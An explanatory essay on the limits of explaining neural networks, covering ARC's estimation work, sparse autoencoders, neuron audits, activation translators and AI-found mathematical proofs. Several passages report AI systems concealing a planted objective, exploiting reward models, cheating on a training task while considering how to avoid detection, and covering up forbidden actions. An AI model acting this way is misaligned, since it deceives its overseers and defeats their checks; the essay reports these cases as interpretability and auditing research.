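An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate removes more than half of the surprise. Together with the last observation, the pattern of NOT gates shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, although the pattern at first seems hardly worth including in the explanation. One of the two halves must therefore be TRUE, which accounts for the remaining surprise.

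The score resembles Kolmogorov's division of a description into structural and random parts. But the reader already has the circuit, so the explanation only needs to account for one surprising fact about it rather than reproduce the circuit.

In surprise accounting, ARC also compares the total surprise with the amount of selection, in bits, that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect that further searching will find a better explanation. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a plain table of those facts may be the best available explanation, which is consistent with Suzuki and Wang's inequality.

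### A network with 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC applied this standard to some very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. Networks in the family ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 weights and compares two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, four for comparisons between quantities calculated from them, and 22 for two near-equalities that make the network so accurate. ARC considers this a full understanding, and has "more-or-less" reached one for a 32-weight network that handles three numbers.

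ARC's researchers have not yet fully explained a network with 432 weights that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One of these approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and the same analysis did not work on them.

The researchers then used the idea behind those five neurons to hand-build a larger network that is right 99% of the time. So they understand one good way to do the task, but not how the trained network does it.

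The network's 432 weights take up about 3,500 bits at 8 bits each, and anyone could read them in a few minutes. Since this description is already short, the difficulty must be in working out the consequences of the weights. Checking every case separately would not help, because the number of cases can grow exponentially as a network gets deeper. ARC notes that an explanation listing them all could become far longer than the weights.

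Nanda and colleagues explained an addition network with 227,000 weights, while ARC struggles with a network of 432. One reason is that the addition network is very regular, with most of its neurons following the same kind of formula. ARC also sets a stricter standard. It wants to derive a network's accuracy from its structure, including the effect of all the untidy parts, whereas Nanda and colleagues could delete those parts and run the network to see whether it still worked.

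### Explanations that people need not read

ARC doesn't expect people to understand large networks fully. *Competing with sampling*, which describes ARC's work in 2025, says that an explanation "could be as large as the neural net itself" and just as incomprehensible to a person. A program would use the explanation to answer questions about the network.

One such question is how often a network will do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million samples.

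ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of its weights, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The program must work from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. ARC also requires the program to answer many different questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply be the answer.

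If the conjecture is true, an explanation as complex as the system could be useful even though nobody could read it. People would have to trust the process that produced it, because ARC does not require the estimating program to check whether the explanation is accurate. ARC hopes to build the explanation step by step during training, using about as much compute as the training does. The plan also depends on a second program that detects catastrophic outputs, and ARC acknowledges that a more capable model might deceive a simple one.

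The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each (about 330,000 weights), the method beat random sampling over a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

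Random networks are a special case, however. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out that they contain no structure that an explanation would need to describe, so the estimating program works without an explanation. The current method does not track unusual combinations of activations, which can matter a great deal in a trained network. ARC has also opened a contest on random networks to outsiders, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

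Progress on trained networks is much more limited. By the end of 2025, ARC had a partial method for networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer was trained. In January 2026, ARC wrote that merely matching random sampling on the 432-weight network would be "a major research breakthrough".

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director considers it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, even in a model with trillions of weights. The director sees less than a 50% chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do its researchers' work.

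## Large language models and the partial explanations found so far

An advanced language model has about a billion times as many weights as the 432-weight network that ARC has yet to explain fully. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that explaining such a model from its smallest parts is probably hopeless.

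The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil a model's behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph. If someone could, they reason, developers could probably make the model far smaller, and would not have needed such a complex system. They add that compression loses rare cases, where risks often arise.

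### From a terabyte to a paragraph

A model stores less information than its file could hold. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, on random strings to measure their capacity. Random strings contain no regularities, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight.

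A terabyte holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each. If models of that size have the same capacity per weight, each can store about 1.8 trillion bits, less than a quarter of the file. That would still fill 3.6 million books of 100,000 words. A model trained on ordinary text uses some of its capacity for methods that may have short descriptions. But even if arbitrary facts took up only a thousandth of the capacity, a complete explanation would fill 3,600 books. So Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about complete explanations, for the same reason as in Suzuki and Wang's inequality.

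A paragraph is a very strict limit, though. An explanation could be thousands of times longer and still be short enough to study. Doctors learn a great deal from anatomy textbooks, even though nobody can hold one in short-term memory.

A short explanation implies that a smaller model is possible only if the explanation is complete and quick to use, because then it is a program that could replace the model. A partial explanation such as "the model answers in the language of the question" might correctly describe billions of replies, but nobody could write a single reply from it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed. If so, these models are already larger than their behaviour requires, and their size is weak evidence that their behaviour has no shorter description.

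The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. This is good evidence that no short set of rules can recognise pedestrians. But a particular mistake can still have a simple cause, as when a written label stuck on an apple led CLIP to misclassify it.

Their point about rare cases matters most for safety. Rao proved that any explanation simpler than the system must be wrong on some inputs, and those may be the ones an inspector cares about most. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining things encourages people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. A rare behaviour can still be easy to describe, as when one secret input unlocks a door. But an account of the model's usual behaviour would miss it, so somebody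 has to look for it separately.

The argument about size therefore doesn't rule out many short explanations, each for one behaviour. Suppose engineers wrote a page on each of 10,000 behaviours. The pages would fill about 40 books, but an inspector who wanted to know when the model gives medical advice would need only a few pages. Nobody could rebuild the model from these pages, so they don't imply that the model could be smaller. But the inspector couldn't tell from them which behaviours were missing, or how two behaviours would interact. Kästner and Crook's warning that explanations for single purposes don't add up to an understanding of the whole applies here too.

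### The record and the top-down alternative

Hendrycks and Hiscott also rely on the field's record, which they consider dismal. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision, looked convincing until a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind researchers worked for months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. Those neurons did worse at the task when the researchers slightly changed its format.

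Evidence of this kind is a reason to doubt particular tools and to test an explanation on new cases before trusting it. It is weaker evidence about what better tools could find. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper posted at Stanford, responds to sceptics by pointing out that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end too, but that precedent shows only that a poor record can be misleading.

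Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them to change how the model behaves. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the method has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and has made them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

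A pattern that corresponds to honesty is a short, partial description of a huge model. It avoids the problem of size by leaving out nearly everything else, and a mechanistic account of one behaviour can do the same. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on which descriptions predict better and help people change the model, not on the size of the weights file.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

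Much of the disappointment in 2025 concerned sparse autoencoders. Researchers developed them because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

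A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It approximates the activations of one layer as a sum of features:

activations = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is a number measuring how strongly that pattern is present. Training favors a small error but allows only a few of the f's to be nonzero at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the ultimate hope that, with a good enough label for every feature, someone could rewrite the entire model in terms people can read.

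The error term is a serious obstacle. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole mechanism requires autoencoders in several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

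Published scores had understated how much was missing. Log loss falls more slowly as models improve, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more progress than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. An autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. The missing features would form a long tail like the one Lillicrap and Kording described in Go. Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that converting loss into computing power is difficult, and that autoencoders might be useful despite their errors.

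In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving autoencoders lower priority. They had tried using the features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and the features did worse than a linear probe, the simple kind of weighted sum McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. Hendrycks and Hiscott treat this as further evidence against mechanistic interpretability.

The test was fair for anyone who needs a detector, but it didn't measure whether a method can find something nobody thought to look for. An autoencoder may do this because it needs no labels. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so they must already know what they want to detect.

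### Tracing one answer at a time

Attribution graphs use features to explain how a model reached a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

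Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There is also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

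The graph is incomplete in two ways. The replacement doesn't reproduce the original's activations exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference for each prompt. These nodes have no interpretation. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word instead of another.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases they published, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

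Labels of ten words each for all 30 million features would fill 3,000 books. A local explanation of why the model answered Austin can be short because it leaves out nearly all of them. But the Dallas graph doesn't show how often the model uses the same steps elsewhere.

Joining the features into one global account is hard, partly because some connections between them look important but have no useful function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses these connections. Many features have to share a limited set of channels, so a strong connection can link two features that are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A good explanation could leave out the connections that do nothing without losing anything, provided that researchers can identify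 them.

### Networks with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks with most of their weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then chose simple tasks, such as picking the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program, and deleted every part of the network that each task didn't need.

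The remaining part was about one-sixteenth the size of the corresponding part of an ordinary network with similar loss. In several cases people could follow it step by step. This supports Queloz and Beckmann's suggestion that networks are hard to read partly because nobody trained them to be readable.

Making a network of a given size sparser made it more readable but less capable. Larger networks improved this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than commercial models have. The experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the training method or from the amount of information a more capable network has to store.

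### The return to single neurons

The case for autoencoders depended on the belief that single neurons mix unrelated features. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped establish that belief, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the famous early examples of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found an image network that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but he now reports that none do.

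He also retrained InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had made many of the early observations. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the design, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

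The two results are not directly comparable because the models, tools and criteria differ. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researchers include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says readers should treat the number as a broad indication.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more formal tests by the same company on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each tested neuron. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text for comparison made the task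 easier.

A harder test measured how well the description could replace the neuron itself. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description alone repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. That is a high score for a short text, but the test replaced neurons one at a time. Replacing them all at once could make the errors add up, as happened when Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices together.

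A group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
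| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If each neuron in the largest Gemma model needed a 20-word description, describing the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take about 57 books of 100,000 words. Many of those neurons probably have related functions that one description could cover, as in the attribution graphs, but nobody could follow even one sentence of the model's writing neuron by neuron.

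A list describing every neuron in the model would be short enough for one person to read. The 286,000 neurons are 21.5% of the total, so the model has about 1.3 million. At 20 words per neuron, a person reading eight hours a day could finish the list in about eight months. The text would contain around 130 million bits, while the weights take up 216 billion bits at 8 bits each. It would therefore leave out most of the detail, including nearly all the exact connection strengths, and the reader would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

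A related problem is that a model seems to spread each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions otherwise have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the output each time, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

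Shone and Dunlap, who did this work with Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A person can therefore learn how a model recalls one fact without explaining how it recalls all the others.

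### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing experiments test whether such partial explanations are good enough to use. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it learned that reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also learned to conceal its objective.

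Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model requests and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much the autoencoders contributed.

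Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later used the same model to test a newer tool, a program that translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they gave the program to AI agents and asked them to find the cause of the model's misbehaviour. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without access to the training data that had produced the objective.

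Single neurons can help with audits too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same with autoencoders.

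The hidden objective fits in one sentence, although the model that pursued it had billions of weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size gives no reason to expect an auditor to miss such an objective. But the researchers had planted a single objective that they could state in advance. Harmful tendencies that arise by accident may be vaguer and depend on many small influences, and finding one doesn't show that there are no others.

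### Translating activations into text

The translation program that helped the agents consists of two modified copies of the language model. The first receives an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result like this:

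share explained = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The translators reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a few paragraphs of text leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

Researchers have used the descriptions to solve some practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and that the descriptions showed it was considering how to avoid detection.

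Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description changes what the model does. They took a description that mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit", edited it to say "mouse", and converted the difference between the two versions into a change in the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme to match about half the time, though some of the resulting lines were odd.

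The translators' descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. With Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Investigators therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring words and check them by other means.

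A high score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. Using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers started a translator on false statements. After training, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started normally, yet more than 99% of its claims were false. The second copy of the model can learn to recover an activation from a false sentence if the falsehoods vary with the text in a regular way. Sutter and colleagues had found a similar problem in causal abstraction, where a flexible enough translation made almost any algorithm fit.

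Even a true description covers only part of what an auditor may want to know. An auditor could learn from it that a model suspects it is taking a test without learning which weights produced the suspicion or whether the suspicion affected the answer. Attribution graphs and interventions address those questions but take more work.

### Why Anthropic set full explanation aside

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific safety problems. Nanda, who had reverse engineered the modular-addition network, was a co-author. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) described a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*. For years, that team had mainly aimed to break models down into readable components and explain fully how these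 produce behaviour. It now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but several of his reasons concern urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

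Translating activations into text has gone better than full explanation, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models. But Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, which fits the measured error rates. People can use a monitor that is right about themes and often wrong about details to decide where to look, but they have to confirm what it reports before acting on it.

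Large language models store too many facts for a person to read a complete explanation of one, whatever tools researchers invent. Researchers' choice of priorities, however, is not evidence that full explanation is impossible, and most of the other failures have more ordinary causes. Autoencoders missed measurable activity, and researchers judged neurons by what activated them while overlooking what the neurons added to the output. Better methods have already reduced some of these problems.

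Researchers do not yet know how much of a model's skill a readable account could cover. The number of neurons per token rises with model size, though more slowly, which suggests that good accounts will get longer as models grow. EleutherAI's idea of rewriting a model from its labels suggests a direct test, in which researchers would replace more and more neurons with simulations based on their descriptions and measure how fast the loss rises. If the 1.3 million descriptions for the largest Gemma model preserved most of its abilities, one person could read a useful account of all its neurons in eight months. If they did not, researchers would still have to find out whether the descriptions were poor or 20 words were too few.

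## Machine-written proofs that people try to understand

When an AI system's answer comes with a proof, people can learn why the answer is right without studying the system. Yampolskiy thinks the best explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct, as when a forced checkmate justifies a queen sacrifice. He infers that some explanations will be too long for anyone to survey and that others do not exist. Mathematics is a good place to test both inferences, because in 2026 AI systems proved several famous results that people had failed to prove for decades.

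### Gödel's theorem and finished computations

Yampolskiy's argument that some explanations don't exist relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that in any consistent theory that has a fixed set of axioms and rules and includes basic arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved. Yampolskiy pairs each decision with a conjecture about whole numbers and each explanation with a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

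He adds that the pairing need not preserve the decision's meaning, but the argument fails if it doesn't. Someone could pair a refused loan with an unprovable conjecture, and we would learn nothing about the loan from the lack of a proof.

A pairing that does preserve the meaning leads to the opposite conclusion. A decision is the output of a computation that has finished. The statement "this program, given this application, stops after a million steps and prints 'refuse'" is proved by the record of those steps, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule. Ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement of this kind. It cannot prove some true statements of the form "this program never stops", which no finished record could establish.

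An inspector may well want to prove that something will never happen, for example that a controller will never open a certain valve. A real controller has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, so in principle a computer could check every state the controller can reach. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, but there are usually too many states to complete it.

The record of a single decision can also be too long for a person to check. A language model with 7 billion weights does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 7 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens. Someone who checked one operation a second would need more than 200,000 years, and would learn only that the model gave this answer.

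A proof that an answer is correct can be far shorter than the computation that found it. A system may take a long time to split a 600-digit number into two factors, but a single multiplication confirms the result. Many true statements have no such quick check.

### Why a short theorem can need a long proof

In a theory that includes arithmetic, no program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking every text up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. Some theorems, for example, have no proof shorter than a trillion times their own length.

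A variation on Gödel's 1931 construction gives an example. Take the statement "this statement has no proof of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", where "proof" means a proof in some particular theory. A proof that short would make the statement false, so if the theory proves only truths, no such proof exists and the statement is true. The theory can also prove the statement, by checking that no text of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it, but that proof must itself have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

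Yet the proof of the same statement in the previous paragraph takes only a few lines, with the extra assumption that the theory proves only true statements. Slightly enlarging a set of axioms can make an impossibly long proof very short.

Long proofs need not be complex in Kolmogorov's sense. A short program can go through all texts in order of length, check each one, and print the first that proves a given theorem. It needs only the axioms, the rules and the theorem, so

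K(shortest proof) ≤ length of the theorem + a constant

The shortest proof therefore contains hardly any more information than the theorem, even if it fills a million books. Like AlphaZero's weights, it can be generated from a short description, but doing so takes a very long time. Arguments from description length give no reason to expect incomprehensible proofs, though a proof may have more steps than anyone has time to follow.

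As with the counting argument, these results show only that some theorems need enormous proofs. The theorems mathematicians care about may not need them, and an AI system's decisions may not need explanations of that length.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that such a map could not contain any of them.

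The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the theorem's computer-assisted proof changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person could check all of it. Nobody had done this for the computer's part, so Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, and is not part of what makes it one.

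Later work on the theorem supports Teller. In the 1990s, four mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a complete proof with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. Mathematicians now have better reason to be certain of the theorem than of most results checked by hand, although they still cannot survey the cases.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to produce a much longer proof. They asked whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof that it is impossible takes up 200 terabytes and would take about 400,000 years to read without a break. The researchers also produced a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can rebuild the proof,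 and the search program and the question together describe it far more briefly. The method is easy to understand, since it divides the colourings into cases and finds a contradiction in each, but the proof gives no simple reason why the limit is 7,824.

The philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, whose 2006 article Yampolskiy cites, distinguishes local from global surveyability, roughly the difference between following each step of a proof and grasping the whole. People can follow every step without grasping the whole. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a new proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof based on Kolmogorov complexity.

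### A machine proof in 27 pages

Specialists have achieved both kinds of understanding with at least one major machine-found proof. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials in variables that are each 0 or 1, whose value always stays between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. The conjecture, now a theorem, says that however many variables there are,

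largest influence ≥ a fixed power of (variance ÷ degree)

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Physical Superintelligence, 2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and that the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes/no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

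Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then studied the proof. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain it in about 27 pages, written with some help from Anthropic's public models. They divide the argument into four main steps and connect each to mathematics that specialists already know, so that experienced readers can grasp it in a few large chunks. Their account is shorter partly because, to bring out the ideas, they guarantee a smaller minimum influence than the original does, but it still proves the conjecture.

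Understanding of the proof has not spread far beyond specialists. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He gives two reasons for believing the proof: the Lean certificate and the experts who had gone through it.

### VP ≠ VNP after one day

The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of products, and the number of products grows rapidly with the size of the table, but the determinant has a shortcut that makes it easy to compute. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. This is essentially the statement VP ≠ VNP.

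Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that for an n-by-n table, the number of operations must be at least n raised to a power that grows in proportion to the cube root of log n. This number therefore eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, and that no human mathematician had checked it when it was released. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts OpenAI's Lean version at about 440,000 lines in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Yet Aaronson (2026) observed in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques. A sixfold difference in length between similar arguments suggests that the size of a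 formal proof, like the size of a weights file, depends heavily on how someone chose to write it.

Within a day, Fortnow outlined Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof has two cases, one using the rank of a matrix and the other using diagonalization, the technique behind Turing's halting theorem. Fortnow also noted that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, although a well-known research programme aimed to solve the problem that way. A specialist can learn from such an outline what to look for, but it falls far short of Blanc and colleagues' account. Aaronson stressed how little he had understood so far.

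### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to n can stray from a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that a written version had reached more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 500 words a page, just reading the words would take a year without a break. At an hour a page, which is more realistic for hard mathematics, it would take about 85 years of eight-hour days.

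The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked in a day. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

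But nobody had understood the argument by then, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). People have since begun to study it. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will probably need years to explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

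The 17 million lines may greatly exaggerate how much there is to understand. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) mentions the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 1,000 lines of Lean for each page of its paper, whereas the Riemann proof has at most 70 for each page of its written version. The written version of the Riemann proof therefore condensed the code very little, and a good author could probably condense it much more.

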